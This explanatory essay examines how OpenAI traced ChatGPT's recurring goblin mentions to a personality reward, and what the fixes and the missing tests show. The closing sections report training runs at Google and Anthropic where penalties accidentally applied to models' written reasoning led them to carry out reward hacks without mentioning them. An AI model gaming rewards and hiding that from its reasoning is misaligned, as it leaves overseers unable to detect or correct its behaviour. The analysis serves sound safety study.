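OpenAI's post traces the habit from ChatGPT's answers back to the Nerdy reward. It doesn't identify the training data that made the reward favour creatures, or even what kind of reward it was.

The reward may have come from a reward model trained on comparisons. OpenAI could then look for pairs in which only one response mentions a creature and count how often that response won. It could remove those pairs, retrain the reward model and score the saved rollouts again. If the gap in scores disappeared, the pairs would be a credible cause. The reward may instead have come from an AI judge with written instructions to favour playful language. There might then be no comparisons to find, and OpenAI would have to edit the instructions and see whether the judge's scores changed. Neither test requires another run of reinforcement learning, because the rollouts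 already exist.

### Did the goblins come first?

One objection is that ChatGPT may have talked about goblins before the Nerdy reward existed. OpenAI says the pattern may have started before November 2025, and some users date it to April 2025. The post doesn't say when OpenAI introduced the reward.

Even if goblins appeared before the reward was introduced, the reward could still have made them more common. It could only reinforce goblins that were already in the rollouts, and those first few could have come from pretraining text or an earlier round of training. The comparison of rollouts and the rising rates during training are evidence that the reward then made goblins more common, which is OpenAI's answer to the objection. This explains the increase better than it explains where the goblins came from. Counts from models trained before the reward existed would help. If goblins were already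 becoming more common in those models, something else must have been causing the increase, and it might have continued to do so after the reward was introduced.

### The fixes and the return of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This is weak evidence about training, because removing a prompt changes how people use a model without changing the model. If former Nerdy users had started getting ordinary responses, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds even if the model's tendency to mention goblins had stayed the same.

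OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt. It is harder to say whether the habit persisted through transfer from Nerdy training or through imitation of old rollouts, since GPT-5.5's training may have included both.

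Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who wanted the goblins back.

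A proper retraining test would train a model from the start without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins. The April post includes no such result. OpenAI's fix would also make the result hard to interpret because it combined removing the reward with filtering the training data, and the filtering might reduce goblin mentions even if the reward had played no part.

### A penalty in the wrong place

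Sometimes the cause lies outside the reward model's data. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

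Counting words worked well for goblins, but here it would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. Searching human comparisons would not have helped either, because the mistake was in which text the penalty covered. Other companies besides Google have made such mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that in one incident Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward function.

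Google also had a comparison that OpenAI's goblin investigation lacked. In a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. There were only two small runs, so some of the difference could be chance, but the comparison is fairly direct evidence that penalising the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks there.
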